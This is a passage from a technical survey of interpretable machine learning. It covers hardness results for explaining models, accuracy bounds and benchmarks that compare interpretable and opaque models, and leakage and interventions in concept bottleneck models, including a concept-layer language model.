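Finding the smallest sufficient reason is even harder with five linear models. Even a program that could instantly solve any NP-complete problem might need to solve exponentially many of them to find it. All four questions are also hard for large ensembles, even if each tree or linear model has a small, fixed size. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones.

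Linear models become hard to explain when designers combine the models' decisions. If designers instead add the two scores and apply a single cutoff, the result is another linear model, and the first column of the table applies.

### What hardness means for small models

All of these results concern the worst case, and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, warns against concluding that such problems are intractable in practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, can take exponential time but hardly ever does, and modern logic solvers routinely handle large problems of types that are hard in theory. If a model has only twenty yes-or-no features, a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations. For a points score with small whole-number weights, a program can solve the subset-sum problem quickly by listing every total that the conditions can reach.

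Being able to read every part of a long model doesn't guarantee that anyone can prove something about the whole. For example, a rule list can encode a 3-SAT puzzle. The list has one rule for each clause, so the clause "A or not B or C" becomes "if A is false, B is true and C is false, return yes". The last rule is "otherwise, return no". The list then returns no for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Each clause's rule has only three conditions, but proving that a list of a thousand such rules never returns no may be very hard. A decision tree for the same function would be easy to check leaf by leaf, but it might need vastly more leaves than the list has rules.

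Whether a question about a model can be answered quickly depends on the model's form, its size and the question itself, so designers who need a guarantee should decide what they want to prove before they choose a model. For example, a lender may want to tell every rejected applicant the smallest number of facts that would have to change for an approval. A program can always work this out quickly for a single decision tree or linear score. If the lender combines two linear scores by vote, it may lose that ability, even though both scores are as readable as before.

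## How accurate interpretable models are, in theory and in tests

Accuracy needs its own guarantees, because a lender can prove that its model never penalises a higher income and still lose money if the model predicts repayment poorly. Small models have some advantage here in theory, but researchers disagree about how much accuracy designers give up in practice by using them.

### What a small number of candidates guarantees

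A model can be less accurate on new cases than on the past cases used to train it, because the training program chose it for doing well on those past cases. The more candidate models the program can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the past cases by luck. If the number of candidates is finite, we can put a limit on how much luck is likely to inflate the chosen model's accuracy.

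Take one candidate, fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error on $n$ training cases falls short of its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a set $H$ of candidates, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $|H|$ times as large. Setting $|H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

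$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound covers all the candidates at once, so it holds for whichever one the program picks.

Consider lists of three rules built from 100 yes-or-no conditions, such as "under 21" or "more than three prior offences", which the designers fixed before looking at the data. There are $100\times99\times98$ ways to choose three different conditions in order. Each of the three rules and the final "otherwise" can answer yes or no, which makes 16 combinations, so

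$$|H|=970{,}200\times16=15{,}523{,}200$$

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the extra term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16.56+3.00}{20{,}000}}\approx0.031$$

If the chosen list gets 30% of the training cases wrong, its true error is at most 33.1%.

Testing a single finished model on 10,000 held-back cases would give a margin of 1.2 points, so choosing among 15.5 million lists adds only about two points. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. For lists of twenty rules built from the same conditions, it is 7.3 points. A neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, so the formula gives a margin of more than 3,300 percentage points, which is too wide to be informative.

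Large networks still often predict new cases well, for reasons that the formula doesn't capture, and a test on held-back cases gives the same 1.2-point margin for a network as for a rule list. Such tests can give a tighter bound than the formula even when data are scarce. With 500 cases, the formula's margin for three-rule lists is 14 points, while setting aside half of the cases for testing gives 7.7. The formula is more useful for explaining why a very small model that does well in training seldom does much worse on new cases.

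The designers must fix the conditions in advance because a program that picks its own thresholds after seeing the data is choosing from far more than 100 conditions. Numerical weights make the number of candidates infinite, at least in theory. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, derives a bound for linear scores that may use only a few parts from a fixed set. For ten parts out of 1,000, with 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 18 points, mostly because of the weights.

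All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. If the police start arresting people for offences they used to ignore, a list that predicts arrests loses its guarantee, however short it is.

### Proofs that no better small model exists

Most programs that grow decision trees choose one question at a time, taking whichever improves predictions most at that step, so they can miss the best tree. Suppose the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the answer, so the program may leave both out of the tree.

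Some programs search more thoroughly and prove that no better model of their kind exists. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which produced Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrest, does this for rule lists, and GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) does it for trees. Both require designers to turn the features into yes-or-no conditions first.

CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest sum of training error and a fixed penalty per rule. It can discard large groups of lists without checking each one. Suppose the penalty is one percentage point per rule, and the best list found so far has three rules and an error of 30%, for a total of 33. Suppose also that two particular rules, placed first in a list, misclassify 32% of all training cases. Later rules can't change those predictions, so every list that begins with these two rules has a total of at least 34, and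 CORELS can discard them all. When no groups remain, the best list found provably has the lowest possible total.

This certificate applies only to the training data, the chosen conditions and the chosen penalty per rule. It does not rule out a better model of another kind, or a rule list that does slightly better on new cases. But it helps designers find out why a small model is less accurate than a large one.

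For example, suppose a search proves that no three-rule list built from a given set of conditions gets fewer than 30% of 10,000 training cases wrong. The list with the lowest true error, whichever it is, doesn't depend on the training data, so its training error is unlikely to exceed its true error by more than 1.2 points. Therefore, with 95% confidence, no such list has a true error below 28.8%. If an ensemble has an error of 25% on a large held-back test, the designers know that more searching among these lists won't close the gap. They need longer lists, better conditions or another form of model.

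Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that methods explicitly designed to produce small models take much longer to train.

### Many models that are nearly as good

The best model usually has many close rivals. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model whose loss is within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best:

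$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \text{Loss}(f)\le\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\text{Loss}(g)+\varepsilon\}$$

If this set is large, it may well contain a model that people can read, and it may also contain one that meets a specification. For example, Rudin's list breaks the requirement that an increase in age alone should never turn "no arrest" into "arrest". A designer could look for a list that meets this requirement among those that are nearly as accurate, and would lose at most $\varepsilon$ in accuracy by choosing it.

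The set of nearly equally accurate models tends to be large when much of the outcome depends on things nobody recorded. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years, for example, depends on chance meetings, neighbours and the police. Without that information, no model can exceed a certain accuracy, and many quite different models get close to that limit. The drawback of a large set is that a person's fate may depend on which of two equally good models the designers happened to choose, because two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could in principle disagree about 60% of them.

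No theorem guarantees that the set contains a readable model. Suppose the task is to tell whether eight independent, fair coin tosses gave an odd number of heads. Knowing any one or two tosses leaves the odds at 50–50, so an EBM, which uses only single-feature curves and pairwise grids, can do no better than a constant. A decision tree needs 256 leaves. Yet a person can state the rule in one sentence, so the difficulty comes from the form of these models, and a readable model of a different form would be perfectly accurate.

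### Rudin's claim about accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that for tabular data with meaningful features, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well if the data is properly prepared. She also criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram's axes have no units, and it isn't based on data.

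One argument for the accuracy of interpretable models is that people can improve a model more easily if they can read it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy data, including free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models in the end were sparse.

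Better features can also help an opaque model, so this example doesn't show that interpretable models are more accurate in general. It does show a weakness of benchmarks, which fix the data before comparing models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *TabArena* that further work on the features could change their ranking.

The COMPAS score needs more than 130 inputs, but according to Rudin it predicts arrest no more accurately than the three-rule list, which uses three inputs.

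The comparison has drawn objections. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, has said that most of the survey's questions concern a person's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs. If so, the comparison was between two small models. Rudin's estimate of the share of scores affected by typing mistakes would also fall from more than half to about 6%, assuming a 1% error rate per input.

COMPAS is also a poor representative of opaque models, since its formula is probably secret rather than complicated. A comparison with modern ensembles would be fairer, and Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well across many types of crime. But reoffending may be hard for any model to predict. In Krishnamoorthy's experiments, the COMPAS data were among the hardest of the real datasets, with AUCs below 0.80. Similar accuracy on such data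 is weak evidence that interpretable models can match opaque ones on tasks where the features hold more information.

Finally, the list gives only a yes-or-no prediction, so a court can't use it to separate high risk from very high risk, as it could with a points score. None of these objections is a reason for a court to prefer COMPAS, because none shows that COMPAS predicts better.

### Interpretable models against each other

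Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interpretable methods so far, with 216 real datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. They tested nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for answering yes-or-no questions. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities, and linear models were worst. EBMs had a slight lead on yes-or-no questions, where most of the other methods, including GOSDT, were hard to rank.

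This suggests that the choice of interpretable method matters a good deal for predicting quantities and less for answering yes-or-no questions. The results can't settle the dispute about the trade-off, because Billa and colleagues tested no opaque models.

Krishnamoorthy compared six methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial and built to test how the methods handle interactions. EBMs had the highest average AUC across all 40, at 0.919, and two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, each had 0.917. The table gives the results for the 24 real datasets. RuleFit extracts rules from an ensemble and adds them up in a linear score. IAIML, Krishnamoorthy's own method, combines short patterns in a linear score and comes in two versions.

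| Method | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML (two versions) | 0.898–0.900 | 134–140 |

The EBMs and the boosted trees are practically tied, which supports Rudin. Models with about 135 parts lose roughly one point. On three small medical datasets of 155 to 768 patients, the better version of IAIML beat all the other methods by 0.5 to 1 point, though picking the better of two versions after the fact slightly overstates its lead.

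A part is a leaf of a tree, a rule, or a single cell in one of an EBM's tables, so the counts are only a rough guide to readability. People read an EBM's curve as a whole, not cell by cell. The pairwise grids are a bigger problem. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that their contours are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what is known about the subject.

Koike's alternative is a sum of 15 smooth hills and valleys, each a function of at most two features. In predicting bicycle rentals, its typical error was 66 rentals, compared with 49 for an EBM with pairs and 100 for an EBM without pairs. On three yes-or-no tasks, it was within two AUC points of the EBM with pairs, and slightly ahead on one. So even among models that everyone calls interpretable, a more readable model can be noticeably less accurate, and the difference varies a lot between datasets.

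### Against the best opaque models

Tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the opaque models to beat. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained once, usually on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the rows with known answers and predicts the answers for the rest in one pass, without further training. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) reports that such models ranked ahead of tuned tree ensembles at the top of the 109-entry TabArena ranking of 16 November 2026. The largest openly available Seldon model, which has 213 million weights, ranked fourth.

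TabArena ranks methods on 51 datasets that Erickson and colleagues selected by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A method rated $\Delta$ points above another should do better on a share of datasets equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means winning 91% of the time. The ranking also has a measure called improvability, which is how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, as a percentage, averaged over the datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the whole ranking as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The EBM, LightGBM and linear entries below combine several tuned versions of each method.

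| Entry | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, in first place) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, beats the EBM almost every time, but by a margin that many users would hardly notice. On a dataset where the average improvability figures held exactly, LightGBM's error would be about 4% lower than the EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's about 17% lower. TabArena measures error on yes-or-no tasks as one minus the AUC, so if the EBM had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM would have 0.904 and Kumo-Tabular 0.917.

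The gap is growing, though. The EBM's improvability on the same 51 datasets was 14.4% when TabArena started in 2025 and has since risen to 20.6%, mainly because the best opaque models have improved. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference on tabular data was easier to defend when interpretable models were compared with random forests and boosted trees.

Each tuned entry in the benchmark averages models trained on different parts of the data, which affects how far these results apply. If the program averages the EBMs' log-odds, the result is still an additive model, but with more pairs to inspect. Averaging their probabilities would make the result non-additive, so the tested EBM may be less readable than the one a hospital would use.

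TabArena also includes only data for which a random split into training and test cases makes sense, the setting in which the bounds above hold. Cheng and colleagues report on a second benchmark, BeyondArena, where some of the test cases come from a later time or from different groups. TabFM, another foundation model, has an expected win rate of 67% against LightGBM there, compared with 89% on TabArena. Different datasets may explain some of that drop, and BeyondArena has no EBM entry. Still, the whole lead may not last if conditions change.

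An opaque model can also help designers build a readable one. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, fitted the foundation model TabPFN to small datasets and used a post-hoc method to find which combinations of features influenced its predictions. They then gave an EBM the four combinations that came up most often. On regression tasks, TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63 among six models, this EBM 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30. The post-hoc explanations only suggest terms, so they need not be faithful for this to work. The finished EBM doesn't use TabPFN, and people can inspect and verify it like any other EBM, although some of its terms may involve three features.

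### Why images are different

Erickson and colleagues left out datasets made from images when it was unclear that methods for tables were a sensible choice. The accuracy gap between simple models and neural networks is much larger on images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a linear model of the pixel values classifies about 92% of the test images correctly, while good neural networks classify more than 99.7% correctly. The networks' error is therefore more than 95% lower than the linear model's, whereas a foundation model's error is typically 17% lower than an EBM's.

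MNIST is an easy task, with small grey images and ten possible answers. Moving a digit two pixels to the right changes the values of many pixels but not which digit it is, so a weight attached to a fixed pixel can't capture the digit's shape. Adding terms for pairs of pixels doesn't solve this, and 784 pixels make 306,936 pairs. Photographs have many more pixels, and their subjects vary in distance, angle and light. People also agree almost perfectly on what most pictures show, so there is little of the noise that makes very different models perform alike when predicting arrests or loan outcomes.

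Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. The resulting networks have an extra constraint, such as having to predict named concepts first. A person still can't follow their calculations from pixel to answer, and the methods of checking every leaf or adding up the extremes of every curve don't apply to them as a whole.

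### When accuracy should outweigh a guarantee

Designers can begin by measuring the accuracy gap on their own data, since benchmark averages are a poor guide to a particular task. Suppose an opaque model and an interpretable one disagree on 400 of 10,000 test cases, and the opaque model is right on 220 of these and the interpretable one on 180. The opaque model is 0.4 percentage points more accurate, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in twenty. When the gap is this small, a useful guarantee easily justifies choosing the interpretable model.

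If the gap is real, its cost has to be set against the cost of what the guarantee prevents. Say that the readable model makes extra ordinary mistakes at a rate $g$, each costing $c$, and that the guarantee rules out a serious failure that the opaque model commits at a rate $r$, each costing $K$. The readable model is then the better choice when

$$rK>gc$$

Nobody knows $r$ when the failure is rare. If 10,000 tests show no such failure, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is no higher than 0.03%. At that rate, a guarantee against the failure justifies losing one percentage point of accuracy if the failure is more than about 33 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. A wrong dose that kills a patient would meet that threshold, but approving a loan that the applicant can't possibly repay might not.

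A more accurate opaque model is the better choice when ordinary mistakes are serious. If 5,000 people in a screening programme have cancer and the opaque model detects one percentage point more of them, it finds 50 more cancers than the readable model. A guarantee that predicted risk never falls with age would do little to make up for missing them. Such guarantees also add little when someone can easily check each output before acting on it, as when a program proposes a proof and a proof checker tests it.

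Designers sometimes don't have to choose between accuracy and a guarantee. Kumar's rule against predicting spreading above deep groundwater would hold for any model if the designers added one line of code that overrides the prediction there. Lattices and monotonic networks guarantee the direction of a feature's effect without being easy to read. But for the car that must brake for pedestrians, giving up accuracy would not provide the guarantee. A readable formula over pixels would miss far too many people, and there would still be no exact definition of a pedestrian to prove it against.

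## Networks that pass through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, an opaque network turns an image into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "has a wing bar", and a simple final layer computes the answer from those scores alone. Ordinary neural networks soon overtook the first versions in accuracy, but interest returned when *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that the gap could be small.

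### From image to concepts to answer

Each training example consists of an image $x$, the correct answer $y$ and a list $c$ of the concepts that people marked as present. The designers take an ordinary image network and resize one of its layers so that it has one output for each concept. With $g$ for everything up to that layer and $f$ for everything after it, the model computes

$$x\ \xrightarrow{\ g\ }\ (\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_k)\ \xrightarrow{\ f\ }\ \hat y$$

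Training uses two losses. One measures how far the answer is from the correct one, and the other measures how far the concept scores are from people's marks. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the two over all examples:

$$\sum_i\Big[L_{\text{answer}}\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the scores close to the marks, while a small one lets training distort the scores wherever that improves the answer. Designers can also train the two parts separately. In sequential training, they train $g$ first and then train $f$ on its scores. In independent training, they train $f$ on people's marks, so $f$ first receives scores from $g$ when the model is in use.

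Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was to identify the species in 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts and a linear final layer. The second was to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a small neural network as the final layer.

| Model | Wrong species | Typical error in X-ray grade |
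|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential training | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent training | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On the X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy. It also let a person correct the model. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that score, and the final layer will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the values that radiologists had recorded. Replacing two of the ten reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models improved the most when all ten were replaced. A jointly trained model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse, which was an early sign that its scores did not measure what their names suggested.

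### Where the guarantee stops

If the final layer is additive, proofs that work for any additive model also apply to it, with concept scores as the features. They cover every possible image, because every image produces some list of scores. But they don't show that the scores correctly describe the knee in the image, which is what the people who rely on the model care about.

Take an invented model that grades a knee from a narrowing score $n$ and a spur score $b$, each between 0 and 1:

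$$s=0.3+1.5\,n+1.0\,b$$

A clinic refers patients to a specialist if the grade $s$ is at least 1.5. Anyone can prove that the grade never falls when either score rises and always lies between 0.3 and 2.8. If both scores are at least 0.5, the grade is at least 1.55, so the clinic refers the patient.

One patient's X-ray has a narrowing score of 0.6 and a spur score of 0.9, which gives a grade of 2.1 and a referral. A second patient has the same narrowing and a larger spur, but the image is underexposed and the spur score is only 0.1. The grade is 1.3, and the clinic sends this patient home. The worse knee gets the lower grade, although every proof about the final layer still holds. The error is in $g$, which is as opaque as any other image network. Ruling out such errors would require an exact definition of a bone spur in pixels, and nobody has such a definition for bone spurs or for pedestrians.

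If a radiologist notices the spur and sets its score to 1, the grade rises to 2.2 and the patient gets the referral. Once someone has checked both findings, the proofs apply to the knee itself and are as reliable as the radiologist's reading. But by then the network has saved little work, because a person has filled in the scores and only the points calculation remains.

Testing can limit how often the scores disagree with the findings, but only at a stated confidence level. Suppose each score is on the wrong side of 0.5 for 3% of 2,000 held-back X-rays. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate for each score is at most 6.0%, with 97.5% confidence. A patient with both findings can miss a referral only if at least one score is wrong, so with 95% confidence this happens in at most 12.1% of X-rays from the same source. Counting the missed referrals directly in the same test would give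 a bound of 8.7% or lower, and this would also work for a fully opaque model. The named concepts help people identify which finding the network missed, but they don't improve the bound.

### What the scores respond to

Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model got 96.9% of the bird concepts right, but the labels it had to match described species rather than individual photographs. The annotators' original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even in a photograph where a branch hides them.

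In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species-wide marks with the original ones and found only about 82% agreement. Annotator mistakes explain part of the difference, but agreement rose only to about 84% among the marks that annotators were most certain of. A network that marked only what is visible in each photograph would therefore probably fall well short of 96.9%, and the easiest way to reach that figure is to recognise the species and fill in its usual traits.

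Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original marks alone, without the photographs. The best one identified the correct species 37.5% of the time, while concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. Because the marks are noisy, 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is large. Much of it seems to come from parts of the image unrelated to the concept being scored. When Saralajew and colleagues changed the network so that each score could depend on only a small patch of the image, the accuracy of a classifier predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, with species-wide marks, the scores for wing, body and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head.

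*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an output, and found that the maps for concepts such as leg colour covered the whole bird. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs on three image datasets and found that a model can predict concepts and answers accurately even when its scores depend on the wrong regions of the image.

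A wing score that depends on the head is right as long as heads and wings go together as they did in training. Koh and colleagues broke a similar link, between species and background, by pasting each species onto one kind of background for training and another for testing. The jointly trained model then got 6.9% of concepts and 48.2% of species wrong, while an ordinary network got 62.7% of species wrong. The concepts made the model more robust, but it was still far from reliable.

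### Leakage

Concept scores can also carry information that their names don't mention. Suppose that two species, A and B, both have wing bars, and that the network's wing-bar score is 0.62 for every photograph of A and 0.68 for every photograph of B. Both scores mean "present", and both are right. Now let the final layer compute the log-odds of species B as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=100\,(\hat c-0.65)$$

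The model assigns B a probability of 4.7% for birds of species A and 95.3% for birds of species B. It separates the two species perfectly, using a feature that they share. Anyone who reads the final layer will wrongly conclude that a wing bar is evidence for B. If a birdwatcher confirms the wing bar on a bird of species A by setting the score to 1, the log-odds rise to 35 and the model assigns B a probability of almost 100%.

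This is leakage, and it can happen without a weight as large as 100, which might arouse suspicion. If all 112 concept scores were 0.06 higher for B than for A, weights of about 0.9 would separate the species just as well. In both cases, the proof that the output never falls as the wing-bar score rises remains valid.

To measure leakage, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. With $H(y)$ for the total uncertainty about the answer, the leakage in concept $j$ is

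$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_j;y)-I(c_j;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

If the two species are equally common, $H(y)$ is one bit. The true concept gives no information about the species, because both have wing bars, but the score gives the whole bit. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. A companion measure quantifies the information each score gives about the other concepts.

Parisini and colleagues tested the measures on three artificial datasets, the birds, and 6,498 pictures of skin lesions. In one comparison, two models that classified artificial images of coloured shapes both had accuracies of 100% on concepts and answers, to the precision reported. When Parisini and colleagues replaced all the scores with the true values, one model stayed at 100% and the other dropped to about 33%. The second model's scores had already been on the right side of 0.5, so the replacement removed only the information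 in the decimals. This model had been trained with a $\lambda$ ten times smaller than the first model's. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the leakage measures distinguished the two models. Across the eight data settings, the correlation between the main measure and the accuracy lost through such replacements ranged from 0.49 for the skin lesions to 0.84.

They also found that leakage increases when concepts are missing or $\lambda$ is small, as one would expect, and when the final layer is too simple. When the answer was not a linear function of the concepts, models with a linear final layer leaked more in seven of nine comparisons, because the scores encoded the interactions that the final layer could not represent. Choosing a simple final layer to make proofs easier can therefore make the scores it depends on less meaningful.

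Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing how well each predicts the answer. This avoids a problem with using a simple difference, where a score's errors about its own concept can cancel out the leaked information. They tested the estimate on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, and in nearly all settings it fell as the true leakage fell. Some estimates from small datasets were negative, most often with random forests, although true leakage can't be negative. The measure still needs testing on real data.

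Both measures rely on people's marks being correct. When every image of a species gets the same marks, the correct list of concepts can already identify the species, so zero leakage would not show that the network used the wing to score the wing bar.

### Whether there is a bottleneck at all

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from the models' design. The concept loss trains each score to contain its concept, but nothing penalises the score for containing other information, so a single number with enough decimal places could in principle encode the entire image.

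They checked this by leaving some facts out of the concept list and trying to recover them from the model's internal scores. In one test, the task was to name the shape of an object in an artificial scene. The scene's orientation was neither a concept nor relevant to the answer, yet the scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about it. An ordinary network's scores removed 42.7%, so the concept loss had cut this extra information by about half.

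Their remedy is a third loss that pulls the internal score towards one fixed value when a concept is present and towards another when it is absent. In the example with two species, it would pull 0.62 and 0.68 together. At its strongest setting, the loss reduced the measured leakage in the shape task to zero, and accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. Guessing among four equally common shapes would give 25%. The listed concepts therefore contained very little information about the shape, and most of the standard model's accuracy came from leakage.

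On the birds, the same setting lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. Leakage about the omitted attributes fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, which could be noise. An extra loss discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out, just as penalizing falling curves doesn't guarantee a monotonic model. A stricter option rounds every score to 0 or 1 before the final layer uses it. Alshami and colleagues found that models with rounded scores leak less but are often less accurate and harder to train.

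### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will usually be too inaccurate to use. It argues for controlling leakage instead of eliminating it.

To support this, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and trained two models with linear final layers. The first used independent training, which allows very little leakage. The second passed 500 unnamed signals to the final layer along with the concept scores, and its training added a loss that penalized wrong answers when all the concepts were set to their true values. The second model, which was leaky, identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for the first. Its concept scores were about as good, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%, and it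 was also more accurate on average as human labels gradually replaced the scores.

The two models also used the concepts similarly. For an average species, their final layers shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights. Two training runs of the non-leaky model shared 4.5. Without the further loss, the leaky and non-leaky models shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed signals supply what the concept list lacks and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction overwrites.

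For a birdwatcher, this is a strong case for the leaky model, which is right far more often and, by these measures, no less open to inspection and correction. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems too strong, because if the final layer receives only rounded concepts, they completely determine its output. The explanation is then complete even when the prediction is wrong.

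The evidence also consists of averages over test photographs, while a guarantee has to cover every value the unnamed signals can take. Suppose the knee model gains an unnamed signal that can add or subtract up to 0.5. The grade still never falls when a concept score rises, but a knee with both scores at 0.5 can now get a grade of 1.05, so the rule about referrals no longer holds. The designers could restore the rule by limiting the signal to 0.05 in either direction, though this would probably remove most of the accuracy the signal was meant to add. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections less dependable when conditions change, and leaves shortcuts aside because they affect neural networks in general, but a guarantee would still have to exclude them.

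### When a correct correction makes things worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, show a limit of the defence in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026). They prove that correcting a model's concepts can do arbitrarily large harm even when the model meets one of the two conditions for benign leakage exactly and the other as closely as one likes.

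However, the rest of the model may have adapted to errors in the concept scores. Suppose the knee network tends to miss spurs in dark images, and training has led an unnamed signal to add 1 to the grade in such cases. For a knee with a spur and a narrowing score of 0.2, the spur score is 0, the signal adds 1, and the grade is correctly 1.6. If a radiologist then sets the spur score to 1, the signal doesn't change, so the model counts the spur twice and the grade rises to 2.6.

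Correcting only some of the concepts can do harm even without leakage. Take a knee with full narrowing and no spur, whose grade should be 1.8. The network gives it a narrowing score of 0.4 and a spur score of 0.9, and the two errors happen to cancel:

$$0.3+1.5\times0.4+0.9=1.8$$

If a radiologist removes only the false spur, the grade drops to 0.9 and the patient loses the referral. Partial corrections like this are likely in practice, because few people will check dozens of concepts for every image.

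Verghese and colleagues measured how common the problem is on the bird photographs. They trained models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for every correction that increases the loss reduced this to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst increase by 93%, with almost no change in accuracy. The remaining harm is small on average, but it could still be large for a particular image, because each of these figures is an average over many photographs.

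If the final layer is additive and there are no unnamed signals, a clinic can get a guarantee from partial checks by ignoring the network's scores for unchecked findings. Once the radiologist has ruled out a spur, the grade for the true findings must lie between 0.3 and 1.8, whatever the narrowing is. That range includes the referral threshold of 1.5, so someone has to check the narrowing before the clinic decides.

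## Large networks: interpretable designs and proofs after training

Ten concepts were enough for the knee X-rays and 112 for the birds. A language model has to write about almost anything, so one with named concepts needs a far longer list, and people could not label a whole training corpus with it by hand. The company Guide Labs automated the labeling for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

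### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs began with 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents. An existing language model tagged each passage with short phrases such as "fishing-techniques", which produced about 500 million tags. Programs clustered similar tags, and a language model named and described each cluster. After merging duplicates and adding short lists for tone and a few other properties, Guide Labs had 33,732 concepts. A smaller network learned to recognise these concepts and then labelled about 11 billion passages.

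These labels are rough. A language model rated a sample of them from 1 to 5 for relevance to the passage, and the average was 2.94. Guide Labs counts a 2 as a success because it means the concept is at least minimally present.

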